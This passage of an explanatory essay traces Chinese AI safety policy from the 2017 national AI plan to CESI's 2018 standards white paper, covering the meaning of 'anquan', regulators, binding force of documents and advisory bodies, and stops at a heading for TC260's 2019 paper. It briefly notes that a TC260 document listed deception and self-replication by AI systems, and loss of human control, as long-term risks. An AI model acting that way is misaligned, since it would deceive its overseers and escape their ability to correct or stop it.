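# Chinese government and industry thinking on AI safety and security since the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

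## Who makes AI policy in China, and what "safety" means in Chinese

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). Most of it dealt with research, industry and training, but the government also promised to write ethical norms and laws for AI and to set up a system for supervising AI safety, in stages up to 2030. Since then Chinese regulators have issued binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Leading firms have signed safety pledges, and senior officials have begun to warn publicly about AI systems that escape human control. Foreign observers disagree about how much of this reflects serious concern for AI safety, partly because they differ over the evidence and partly because of a problem of translation.

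### One word for safety and security

In English, "safety" usually means freedom from accidental harm, and "security" means the protection of people or states from attack, theft or political threat. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) lists the fields Chinese engineers use the word for, including AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and the functional safety of machines. A meeting about "anquan risk" could concern any of them, so the paper proposes a separate term, *anbaoxing* (安保性), for security alone. *Anquan* is also common in Chinese policy documents. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a text analysis of American, European and Chinese AI documents, counted it 196 times in the Chinese set, compared with 371 for "artificial intelligence", and no other leading term in that set was linked to more of its neighbours.

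Translators therefore have to decide what a Chinese official meant. A short passage on AI supervision in the 2017 plan shows how much that decision can matter. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by specialists on Chinese technology policy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that it used "security" throughout the passage instead of choosing between "safety" and "security" by context, and he posted a new translation of the passage under fortyeridania's forum post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017).

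| Chinese phrase | DigiChina | Wei Dai |
|---|---|---|
| 安全监管和评估体系 (the heading) | security supervision and evaluation system | safety supervision and evaluation system |
| 国家安全 | national security | national security |
| 安全防护体系 | security protection system | safety and security protection system |
| 安全监测预警机制 | early warning mechanism of AI security monitoring | AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism |
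| 安全可控 | secure and controllable | safe and controllable |
| 网络安全 (twice) | cybersecurity | cybersecurity |
| 安全认证 | security certification | safety certification |

Someone who reads only the DigiChina version will probably take the passage for a programme to guard the state and its networks, while Dai's version reads much more like a plan to test AI systems and stop them doing harm. The contents fit both descriptions. The passage opens with research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, which suits DigiChina's word better. It ends with methods for testing the complexity, uncertainty and interpretability of AI systems (how far people can understand why a system behaves as it does), which suits Dai's better. Neither word is a natural fit for the parts in between, on jobs and social ethics. Dai's version is probably the better English because it lets the sense change from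 sentence to sentence, but the officials who drafted the Chinese did not have to choose. DigiChina's translators did not always use "security", and near the start of the same plan they wrote of "potential safety risks and challenges".

Later translators have made different choices. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, used "security" for most of a 2019 Chinese white paper on AI standards and defaulted to it when in doubt. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security", as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. These differences can mislead people who read only English. In 2024 CSET translated the title of an official document on generative AI as "Basic Safety Requirements", but *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls the national standard that developed from it "Basic security requirements".

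Anquan also has a political sense, which for years was the leading one for the main regulator. Its officials speak of "content security", meaning that what an AI system writes must not undermine the Party's control of information. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville pointed out that a 2025 safety standard for chatbots lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville concluded that foreigners hear more agreement in Chinese talk of "AI safety" than there is. The chief example was a safety pledge that Chinese AI firms signed in December 2024, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, had taken as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts think alike about the need to prevent catastrophic risks. Colville also cited Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan as holding that the Chinese term has begun to include international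 worries, including worries about human survival. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) also warned that Beijing's concerns remained tied to geopolitical competition. Colville's and Sheehan's positions are closer than they look, because a word this broad can gain a new meaning without losing the old one. To know what a Chinese text means by the word, one has to look at which risks it lists.

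The newer meaning is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main concern is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. This complicates supervision because a duty placed on the developer does not cover every copy.

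### The institutions

China has two parallel hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state. According to Sheehan's 2026 map of the AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Party holds the real power and steers state bodies through its own commissions and through Party committees inside them. The most senior bodies give direction and approval, while the ministries and agencies below them write almost all the rules.

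- The Politburo, the Party's leadership of about two dozen people, sets the general line. It held study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, and officials take their cue from these and from the resolutions of the Party's larger plenary meetings.
- The State Council issues the big development plans, including the 2017 plan and the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.
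- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner. After the launch of ChatGPT the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy between ministries, though nobody announced this. It also runs AI+.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI services, and is the lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules. It doubles as the office of a Party commission, which gives it a short line to the top.
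- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) ran the 2017 plan and the expert committees that wrote China's AI ethics principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mostly advised the leadership on science strategy and has had less to do with regulation.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them.
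- The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), under MIIT, brings companies and researchers together to draft AI standards.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank also under MIIT, tests AI models, publishes research and manages an alliance of AI companies.
- TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of the standards on AI safety. It belongs formally to the national standards body, but Sheehan groups it with the organisations under the CAC.
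- CNCERT, the national emergency response team for computer networks, warns the public about flaws in AI products. With TC260 it published the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official catalogue of AI risks and remedies.

The police, the foreign ministry and the state security ministry have smaller roles. In practice, the same few institutions often work together. For example, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing.

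No single body in China has clear authority to judge a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this problem in Beijing and a similar one in Washington as a practical obstacle to talks between the two. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, does not fill this gap. It is a network of existing institutions, and Sheehan is unsure whether it has any power beyond theirs. Sheehan also cautions that outsiders see little of the rivalry between Chinese agencies, so any account of who makes AI policy in China is partly informed speculation.

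### What each kind of document binds

Headlines about "new Chinese AI rules" can refer to anything from a statute to a think tank's report. These are the main kinds of documents, roughly from most to least binding.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Everyone | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since its 2025 revision |
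| Administrative regulation | State Council | Everyone, within the limits of the laws | Network data regulations of 2024, which also cover AI training data |
| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several together | Firms and people in the field it covers | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and generative AI (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (code GB) | National standards authorities | Firms whose products it covers | Labels for AI-generated content (2025) |
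| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The same authorities | Nobody by itself | Security requirements for generative AI (2025) |
| Technical document | A committee such as TC260 | Nobody formally | The 2024 forerunner of that standard |
| Plan | State Council or a ministry | Officials, who must work towards its targets | The 2017 plan |
| White paper | CESI, CAICT and similar institutes | Nobody | CESI's AI standards paper of 2018 |
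| Industry pledge | Firms, usually through an alliance | The signatories, by reputation only | The AI safety commitments of December 2024 |

The entries in the lower half of the table have more force than the third column implies. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must file it with the CAC and carry out a self-assessment. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng explained that these self-assessments largely followed a technical document from TC260, which firms had no formal duty to follow. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) had already noted that domestic standards work like regulation, because officials can audit companies against them.

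A more authoritative text can cover fewer risks, however. The same TC260 document advised firms to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication by AI systems. When the committee began turning it into a national standard, which carries more authority, it left those risks out of the first draft. It is also hard to know how well firms comply with the less binding texts. CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, an annotated list of generative AI standards, said it was unclear how far companies racing to build new models would heed them, and criticized the authorities for often withholding the full text of new standards for months.

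*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) accepts that Party leaders can ignore their own rules whenever they like, but argues that the rules still matter because companies must follow them, and specific requirements on training data, labels and filings change what companies build. This argument seems right for the departmental rules, which the CAC enforces, but it is much weaker for plans, ethics principles and pledges.

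Party resolutions are not in the table because they have no place in the legal order, but officials treat them as instructions. Ng considers plenary documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The table's top row has almost nothing on AI. China has no general AI law, although legal scholars have circulated several drafts. In November 2026 the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster legislation covering the whole life of an AI model, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. By then, work had begun on a mandatory national standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

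### Multi-stakeholder and multilateral processes

Chinese agencies consult widely before they issue a rule. They invite scholars and firms to comment, publish drafts and sometimes make concessions. The final 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, were much less restrictive than the draft. But the agency decides whom to invite and which suggestions to keep. People have long argued about whether this is enough participation, using terms from debates over internet governance.

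In the early 2000s the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit organisation in California, managed the internet's system of names and addresses under an agreement with the US government. China and a number of other states wanted an intergovernmental body to make these decisions instead. The United States and its allies defended an arrangement in which engineers, companies and civil society groups took part alongside governments. At a UN summit in Tunis in November 2005, the two sides agreed on the Tunis Agenda, which left ICANN in place and created an Internet Governance Forum that was open to anyone but had no power to make decisions. The agenda included language each side could cite, describing internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles" while also declaring that policy authority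 over public issues online "is the sovereign right of States".

The quarrel produced two terms. In a *multi-stakeholder* process, governments, firms, researchers and civil society groups all take part in rule-making in their own right. In a *multilateral* process, states make the rules among themselves, usually through the United Nations, and consult others as they see fit. The list of participants does not always show which kind a process is. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) names companies, research institutes, "civil organizations" and individuals among those who should build consensus on AI safety, and a Western multi-stakeholder body could have written the same sentence. The better test is whether a group can choose its own delegate and object in public without losing its seat.

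By that test, the Chinese approach to global AI rules leans clearly towards the multilateral. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a programme built on sovereignty and cooperation between states, with little attention to non-governmental actors and no commitment to rights. DigiChina's 2018 article warned that Chinese success in international standards bodies might weaken the independent civil society voices that inform the debate in Europe and North America. The same article traced Beijing's eagerness to join those bodies to a grievance from the ICANN years, when others wrote the rules of the global internet without Chinese representatives present.

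## 2017: The national AI plan and its advisory committee

### How the plan came about

The 2017 plan started as a proposal from senior scientists and engineers. In July 2016 Xu Kuangdi, a former vice-chairman of China's main political advisory body, and other academicians (members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering) urged the leadership to launch a major AI research programme. The leadership quickly agreed and decided to add a national plan. Vice Premier Liu Yandong oversaw the work. MOST, the NDRC and the Academy of Engineering led the drafting, starting from studies the Academy had already organised. Several hundred experts took part, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, approved the result. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, gave this account at a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after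 the plan was published (State Council Information Office, 2017).

Li told reporters that the drafters had sought opinions widely, but the experts Li listed were academicians, scholars from leading research universities and AI specialists from companies. Li did not mention trade unions, consumer groups or other civil society organisations. The general public may not have been consulted either. On 29 June the science minister, Wan Gang, told a conference in Tianjin that the plan was ready and would soon go out for public review, as Ma and Zhang (2017) reported in *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*. The State Council dated the finished text 8 July, nine days later.

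Most commentators at the time focused on growth. In Ma and Zhang's article, Baidu's chief executive Robin Li predicted that China would lead the world in AI because it had about 700 million internet users who readily adopt new technology. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, hoped the plan would push firms towards basic science and help them invest abroad. The plan had similar priorities. Its opening section called AI a new focus of international competition and admitted that China lacked original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

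Singer and Sheehan (2025) point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders at the time knew AI mainly through applications such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They did not yet see what generative AI could become. The plan's drafters mostly had in mind the dangers of driverless cars, robots and the misuse of personal data.

### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

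The drafters set goals for three dates. Each set has one item on technology, one on industry and, last, one on people and rules.

| By | Technology and industry | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries; core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies; core industry over 400 billion yuan | First system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies; "AI security assessment and control capabilities" |
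| 2030 | World-leading overall and the world's main centre of AI innovation; core industry over 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

The plan's goals for rules are much vaguer than its goals for industry. An official can check whether an industry has passed 400 billion yuan, but almost any set of documents would count as the "initial establishment" of a legal system. The plan requires annual and mid-term evaluations, though it is unclear what an evaluator would have measured for the goals on rules. Li Meng's summary of the three stages for reporters covered only technological standing and omitted the goals for rules.

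Ethical norms come before laws in this sequence, probably because a ministry or expert group can issue norms without waiting for the national legislature. The capabilities due by 2025 require more than published documents, since a government needs test methods, laboratories and staff to assess or control an AI system.

### Liability, ethics and "robot alienation"

Most of the plan's detail on safety is in Part V, which follows the chapters on research, industry and funding. One of its six headings covers laws and ethics, and another covers supervision and testing. The other four cover tax relief and similar support, technical standards and patents, retraining for workers, and popular science.

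The plan's section on law is headed, in DigiChina's translation, "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI". The plan called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and information security. It also called for a system of traceability and accountability, so that when an AI product does harm, investigators can find out what went wrong and who is responsible. Driverless cars and service robots were to get safety rules first because they were closest to the market. The stated purpose of these rules was to lay a legal foundation for the technology's rapid application.

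One clause in this passage is more radical than its English translations suggest. DigiChina's translators wrote that the government should "clarify the main body of AI" and its rights and obligations. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), has "the legalities of AI". The Chinese phrase, *falü zhuti* (法律主体), is the ordinary legal term for a party that can hold rights and owe duties. The clause could mean that lawmakers should settle which people and firms are responsible for an AI system, or whether the system itself could be such a party.

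The ethics code has also been translated misleadingly. DigiChina's version has "an ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products", which sounds like a code for the products. In the Chinese text, available on the website of the accountants' institute CICPA, the code is for the people who research, develop and design the products, and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translated it that way. So the drafters were thinking of professional ethics, like the codes doctors and engineers have. They also called for assessments of AI's potential harms and benefits and for ways to handle emergencies in "complex AI scenarios", but gave no example of such an emergency.

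The passage ends with international cooperation and names two problems that all countries share: safety supervision and "robot alienation" (机器人异化). Nobody outside the drafting group seems to know for certain what the second term means. Wei Dai discussed it with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, in the comments on fortyeridania's forum post. Dai explained that the characters literally mean "different" or "abnormal" plus "transform", that Chinese writers mostly use the word for Marx's theory of alienation, and that a web search for the combination with "robot" found little besides this plan. He guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien values. Krueger passed on a friend's guess that they meant people alienated by losing their jobs to robots.

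The word had a third use in Chinese debates on AI. ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China* summarises an essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who listed alienation between people as a near-term risk of AI, separate from unemployment and from the long-term risk of superintelligence.

Dai's guess fits the sentence best, because the phrase describes something that happens to robots and the plan covers jobs elsewhere, under domestic headings. If Dai is right, the State Council put a form of the loss-of-control problem on its international agenda in 2017. But it used only two words, did not define them, and gave no ministry a related task, so this is weak evidence that any senior official was worried about the problem.

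### Supervising design and use

The passage on supervision is more concrete. The plan divides AI regulation into two tiers of equal weight: accountability for design, under which developers answer for how they build a system, and supervision of use, under which officials monitor the system once it is in use. Together the tiers were meant to cover the whole process, from the algorithm through the product to its application. This is broader than regulating only the algorithm or only the product when it goes on sale.

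For the supervisors to have anything to go on, somebody has to test the systems. The drafters therefore asked for:

- regular evaluation of AI research and applications as they develop, looking at complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and possible economic effects;
- systematic test methods and a set of indicators;
- a testing platform that works across different fields of AI;
- certification of AI products for anquan, along with assessments of their key performance.

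They also wanted an early-warning mechanism, stronger cybersecurity for AI products, industry self-discipline, and heavier penalties for data abuse and privacy violations. In the Chinese text, the aim was to "regulate" (规制) the development of AI within a safe and controllable range. The English versions leave out that verb, which makes the sentence sound more like a hope than it is.

These penalties come in a sentence about industry and enterprises. Elsewhere the plan calls for more intelligent monitoring for policing, counter-terrorism and neighbourhood management, with biometric identification and early-warning systems. Its opening part presents AI as a way to detect changes in the mood of groups and so help maintain social stability. Much of the plan's treatment of anquan therefore concerns what AI can do for the authorities. Part V has no safeguard aimed specifically at the state's own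 use of these tools.

### Jobs first, ethics later

The New Generation AI Development Plan tells officials to watch AI's effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The opening part of the plan has a longer list of risks, saying that AI may change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social theory, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The same part calls for "vigorously developing" AI while preventing these risks. Neither passage suggests that a risk might be a reason to develop AI more slowly.

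In *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), by the state news agency Xinhua, vice minister Wang Zhigang repeated the list and said AI might bring such problems "just like other new technology". At the briefing, a reporter raised the recent controversy over Baidu taking a driverless car onto Beijing's Fifth Ring Road. Li Meng replied that AI's development was somewhat uncertain but that its effects on the economy and society were controllable overall. On jobs, Li said that machines had put craftsmen out of work and assembly lines had displaced workers in older factories, but that technology had created far more jobs than it destroyed. Li said the state's task was to forecast the demand for labour and retrain people accordingly.

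Li seems to have meant this, because officials did little about the "near-term" worry for years. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan attributes the long lack of concern to Chinese leaders' life experience. A 60-year-old official has lived through constant economic upheaval, with GDP per head growing 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. People kept adapting, so one more disruption looks manageable to that official.

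Li told reporters that most international opinion expected "strong AI", close to human intelligence, only around 2050, after breakthroughs in brain science, and super-intelligent AI later still. Neither Li nor the reporters mentioned that people might lose control of such systems. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the way China's AI community talks about safety changed markedly in the two years before August 2024.

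### The Strategic Advisory Committee

In the last part of the plan, the State Council ordered the creation of an office to promote the plan's implementation and a committee to give strategic advice. MOST presented both at a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation lead, compiled the record of the committee and profiles of its members.

The advisory committee had 27 members and was headed by Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist who had worked on computer graphics, computer-aided design and AI. Pan had been president of Zhejiang University and then executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to the profile in CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* of a similar expert group. Pan and 16 other members were academicians, three were researchers at institutes, two were professors and five came from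 industry. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) lists their jobs and fields. At the kick-off meeting, MOST also chose four companies to build national "open innovation platforms", according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from USITO, a trade association of American technology firms. All four companies had a seat on the committee.

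| Member | Firm | Position | Platform given to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Wanli | Alibaba | Data scientist | Smart cities |
| Wang Haifeng | Baidu | Head of the AI group and of Baidu Research | Automated driving |
| Yao Xing | Tencent | Vice-president | Medical imaging |
| Hu Yu | iFlytek | Senior vice-president and head of its research institute | Voice |
| Yu Kai | Horizon Robotics, a maker of AI chips | Founder and chief executive | None |

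The academicians worked mostly on computing, automation and chips, though one was an immunologist and another an urban planner. Several members had links to defence. Lü Yuegang came from the armed forces, Liu Zhong came from the National University of Defense Technology, and Wu Manqing specialised in defence electronics. Li Bin, a cybersecurity specialist from a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology, came closest to being a safety specialist. No member's listed field was ethics, law or labour economics.

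The committee had a technical membership and a broad remit. Under the plan, it was to study far-sighted and strategic questions about AI, and to advise on and assess major decisions. At the meeting, Wang Zhigang described its role more narrowly, as advising on "major deployments". Min Wanli told a Chinese business newspaper that the committee would guide the government on AI matters, especially the growth of the AI industry. None of these descriptions mentions safety or rules it out.

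Very little is known about what the committee did. Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one other event that all its members attended, a work conference of the Promotion Office on 15 February 2019. A body that advises officials in private would get little press coverage, so this does not prove it was idle. According to SHEITC's *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019), a notice from the city's industry commission, Pan was deputy head of Shanghai's own AI strategy committee in January 2019, under Xu Kuangdi, the academician behind the 2016 proposal. Another member, Gao Wen of Peking University, was deputy chief of the advisory group at the Ministry of Education. Any influence the committee had probably came through members like these, who sat on several such bodies at once.

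The Promotion Office, inside MOST, handled the administrative work and brought together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. Triolo and Goodrich count 15 agencies besides MOST, and say that three organisations of the armed forces had seats. They date the office to September 2017, while Murphy and USITO say it started at the November meeting. The State Council may have assigned the roles in September and left MOST to announce them two months later. At the November meeting, MOST's leaders asked government, industry and universities to work together on preventing risks to employment, ethics and privacy.

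### Who was missing, and Xue Lan

The committee did not include the people in China who were already thinking about AI risk, such as Zhao Tingyang and Huang Tiejun. Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, was writing about the prospects of advanced AI as early as 2015, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Zeng Yi, a researcher on brain-inspired AI who was later prominent in AI ethics, was not a member either, but he became an invited expert at MOST's AI research centre in 2018, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* page. No civil society group had a seat, and no firm or university is known to have picked its own delegate.

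Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, was the only member whose main subject was how governments handle technology. Xue later became chair of the Governance Expert Committee, the separate body that wrote China's 2019 ethics principles, and still held that post in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Xue, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao among the policy entrepreneurs who gained a bigger platform through CnAISDA. Neither Fu nor Yao had been on the 2017 committee. In May 2026 Xue took part in a discussion of the risks of advanced AI that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill.

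The committee is therefore connected to later work on AI safety, but only through Xue, whose views also retain much of the 2017 framing. In the speech translated as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), Xue compared AI with the early motor car, which spread only once there were roads, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights. Xue argued that AI needs its own equivalents, such as auditing, certification and liability rules. The 2017 plan had already called for certification and liability rules for the same reason, that safety rules help make wide use possible.

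### MIIT's action plan

A few weeks after the kick-off, on 12 December 2017, MIIT issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry up to 2020. The plan shows what a ministry took from the State Council's text when setting its own tasks. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows that it consists mostly of product targets. By 2020, facial recognition was to detect more than 97% of faces in complex moving scenes and identify more than 90% correctly. Speech recognition in Chinese was to reach an average accuracy of 96%. The plan set similar numerical targets for drones, medical imaging, translation software, sensors and chips.

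Ethics is missing. The nearest thing is a single line near the end on the need for research into policies, laws and regulations so that the industry can develop in a healthy way.

MIIT gave more attention to testing. It wanted a system for evaluating how intelligent, reliable and safe the main AI products were, with a pilot platform run by third parties. It also wanted the framework of an "AI security prevention and control system" by 2020, together with a platform for testing, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. MIIT thus wanted to build an early version of the assessment capabilities that the State Council had promised for 2025. Its examples were finding software vulnerabilities and detecting attacks on smart cars and smart homes, so the ministry was focusing on the security sense of anquan and treating it as a branch of cybersecurity.

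### Boilerplate or a programme?

Foreign specialists disagreed about the 2017 plan from the start, even within the commentary that DigiChina published with its translation. In it, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre likened the plan to a wish list for Santa Claus, with little on how to reach its goals except by spending money. He thought some sections and phrases were there only to placate a bureaucracy that needed consensus. He did not single out the safety passages, so calling them boilerplate extends his point. He also warned against dismissing such plans, since officials spend real political capital on them. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster called the plan's attention to regulation, law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". Readers who take the safety passages seriously have also grown more confident with time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group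 that warns of human extinction from AI, and its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the plan.

The evidence from 2017 favours Creemers. The goals for rules had no numbers, the vice minister left them out of his summary, the advisory committee had one member who studied governance, and MIIT dropped ethics within five months. Later events give Triolo and Webster more support, but that evidence is mixed.

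China met about half of the 2020 target. The Governance Expert Committee published ethical principles in 2019, but regulation lagged. Singer and Sheehan describe 2017 to early 2020 as a period of minimal regulation, with only preliminary responses to recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Binding rules on the two took effect in March 2022 and January 2023, respectively.

China did fairly well on the legal part of its two-part 2025 target. At the end of that year Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, judged that the basic legal structure was largely in place, citing three general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and specific rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition. There was still no general AI law, as the law firm HSF Kramer also notes, and Singer and Sheehan report that the government had put off its plans for one. Whether this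 means China missed the target depends on how one reads "initial establishment", and a Chinese official could reasonably say that it did not.

It is harder to conclude that China developed the "AI security assessment and control capabilities" that the plan set as a goal for 2025. The CAC became able to check AI services before and after launch, and 238 generative AI services filed with it in 2024, up from 64 the year before. But its audits concentrated on whether chatbots gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system for supervising AI safety, nearly the same thing the State Council had called for in 2017. Party resolutions often repeat old phrases, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that the leadership considered the work unfinished a year before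 the deadline.

A match between promises and later events would also not show that the promises caused the events. Two facts suggest that they were not the main cause:

- The plan put a leading group for science and technology reform in charge, with MOST running the daily work, and that group was also meant to push forward AI law. Triolo and Webster saw the whole plan as an attempt by a declining MOST to stay relevant. The binding rules came from the CAC, which Singer and Sheehan describe as marginal to AI policy before 2020.
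- The CAC's first rules dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, because these threatened the Party's control of information. Control of information is not on the drafters' list of AI's risks, and the two dangers they ranked, jobs and social ethics, did not set the order in which regulators acted.

Some of the later regulatory tools do match the plan. The CAC made companies register their algorithms, which resembles the plan's proposal to supervise a system from its design to its use. Because the State Council had issued the plan, later officials could also cite it when they asked for testing or traceability. The safety passages look most like a standing permission to regulate. They made it normal for Chinese officials to expect AI rules years before there were any, and let whichever agency was strongest at the time decide what the rules would cover.

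## 2018 to 2021: The first standards papers on AI safety and ethics

The first Chinese officials to write at length about AI safety after July 2017 were specialists in technical standards. The 2017 plan had asked for a system of AI standards, and standards were quicker to produce than laws because the committees, staff and contacts with companies already existed. CESI was at the centre of this network. It runs the secretariats of the two national committees that draft most AI standards, TC28 (information technology) and TC260 (Zhu 2024, *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*).

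The 2017 plan uses the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times, almost as often as the word for "policy", according to an analysis by Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks that DigiChina published in June 2018. They thought the government wanted standards mostly for commercial reasons. A company whose patents go into an international standard collects royalties from everyone who builds to it, and a popular Chinese saying ranks companies that make standards above those that make technology or products. Officials also wanted prestige abroad. Safety was a lesser motive. It mattered partly because a well-publicised accident with a service robot or a face recognition system could turn the public against AI, and testing standards might prevent one.

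### CESI's white paper of January 2018

CESI compiled its first white paper on AI standards under the guidance of the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards authority. Of the 30 contributors it listed, 21 were companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The rest were universities and research institutes. In the preface, CESI (2018) wrote that China and the rest of the world were starting from roughly the same point, so China could seize the "commanding heights" of AI standards if it moved fast.

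Section 3.3, on safety, ethics and privacy, takes up about three of the white paper's more than 50 pages. An English version is in DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018). The argument on safety goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system, once started, makes decisions without further instructions from a controller.
2. Some decisions may have consequences that nobody foresaw, and the designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict the risks.
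3. Nuclear technology needs heavy infrastructure, but anyone with the right skills can make AI products anywhere with a computer and the internet. The authorities cannot easily track the programs or control how they spread.
4. Traditional controls are therefore not enough, and regulators must make sure that AI meets ethical requirements.
5. What an AI system ends up doing depends partly on its initial settings. Its design goals must therefore match the interests, ethics and morals of most people, so that it still makes fairly safe decisions in different environments.

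The last step is close to what Western researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. That step is much clearer than the 2017 plan's two words on "robot alienation".

Step 4 is the weakest. If officials cannot see who is building AI, they cannot check the builders' ethics either, and the people most likely to do harm have the least reason to comply. Step 3 is also less true of frontier AI now, because training the most capable models takes very expensive data centres, but it still holds for anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

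CESI's white paper called for laws setting out the duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and users, and for international cooperation, since the people behind one system may come from countries with no common rules. It did not explain how to check a system's goals. Separately, it called for regulation and assessment of AI systems that might threaten human life.

They also proposed two ethical principles. Under the principle of human interests, AI should ultimately serve human welfare, which includes respecting human rights and protecting people against biased decisions. Their example was a university that trains an admissions system on past decisions. If the old procedure discriminated against women, the system may repeat and worsen the bias.

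The principle of liability has two parts:

- *Transparency* applies to development. People should know how and why a system reached a decision, because otherwise they cannot work out who is to blame for it. The drafters added a warning about hazards that arise when several AI systems work together.
- *Consistency of rights and responsibilities* applies to use. Companies should keep records and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their products. In return they may keep their core parameters secret.

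The drafters were unusually candid for a group that included 21 companies. They wrote that neither business nor government had fully put the second part into practice. They blamed this mainly on engineers and design teams, who "tend to ignore ethical issues", and on an industry that was not used to considering the needs of different groups. They also wrote that AI companies had not balanced trade secrets against transparency.

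The drafters were even more candid about privacy. AI can infer private facts from public data and use one person's data to learn about friends, relatives and colleagues who never consented. The drafters concluded that consent at collection is not enough and that the law must also limit how organisations use data. They also applied this concern to the state, which the 2017 plan had not done. They wrote that AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data, so the harm that departments and individual officials could do by misusing it deserves attention.

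The warning came without a remedy, however, and other parts of the white paper conflict with it. The preface repeats the 2017 plan's hope that AI will detect changes in the public mood. The company case studies, which Han (2018) listed for the technology news site Synced, include crowd identification for public security and large-scale face recognition. So I would not read section 3.3 as the position of everyone who signed the white paper. It looks more like a few pages in which the specialists on ethics and privacy could write what they wanted.

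### TC260's white paper of 2019

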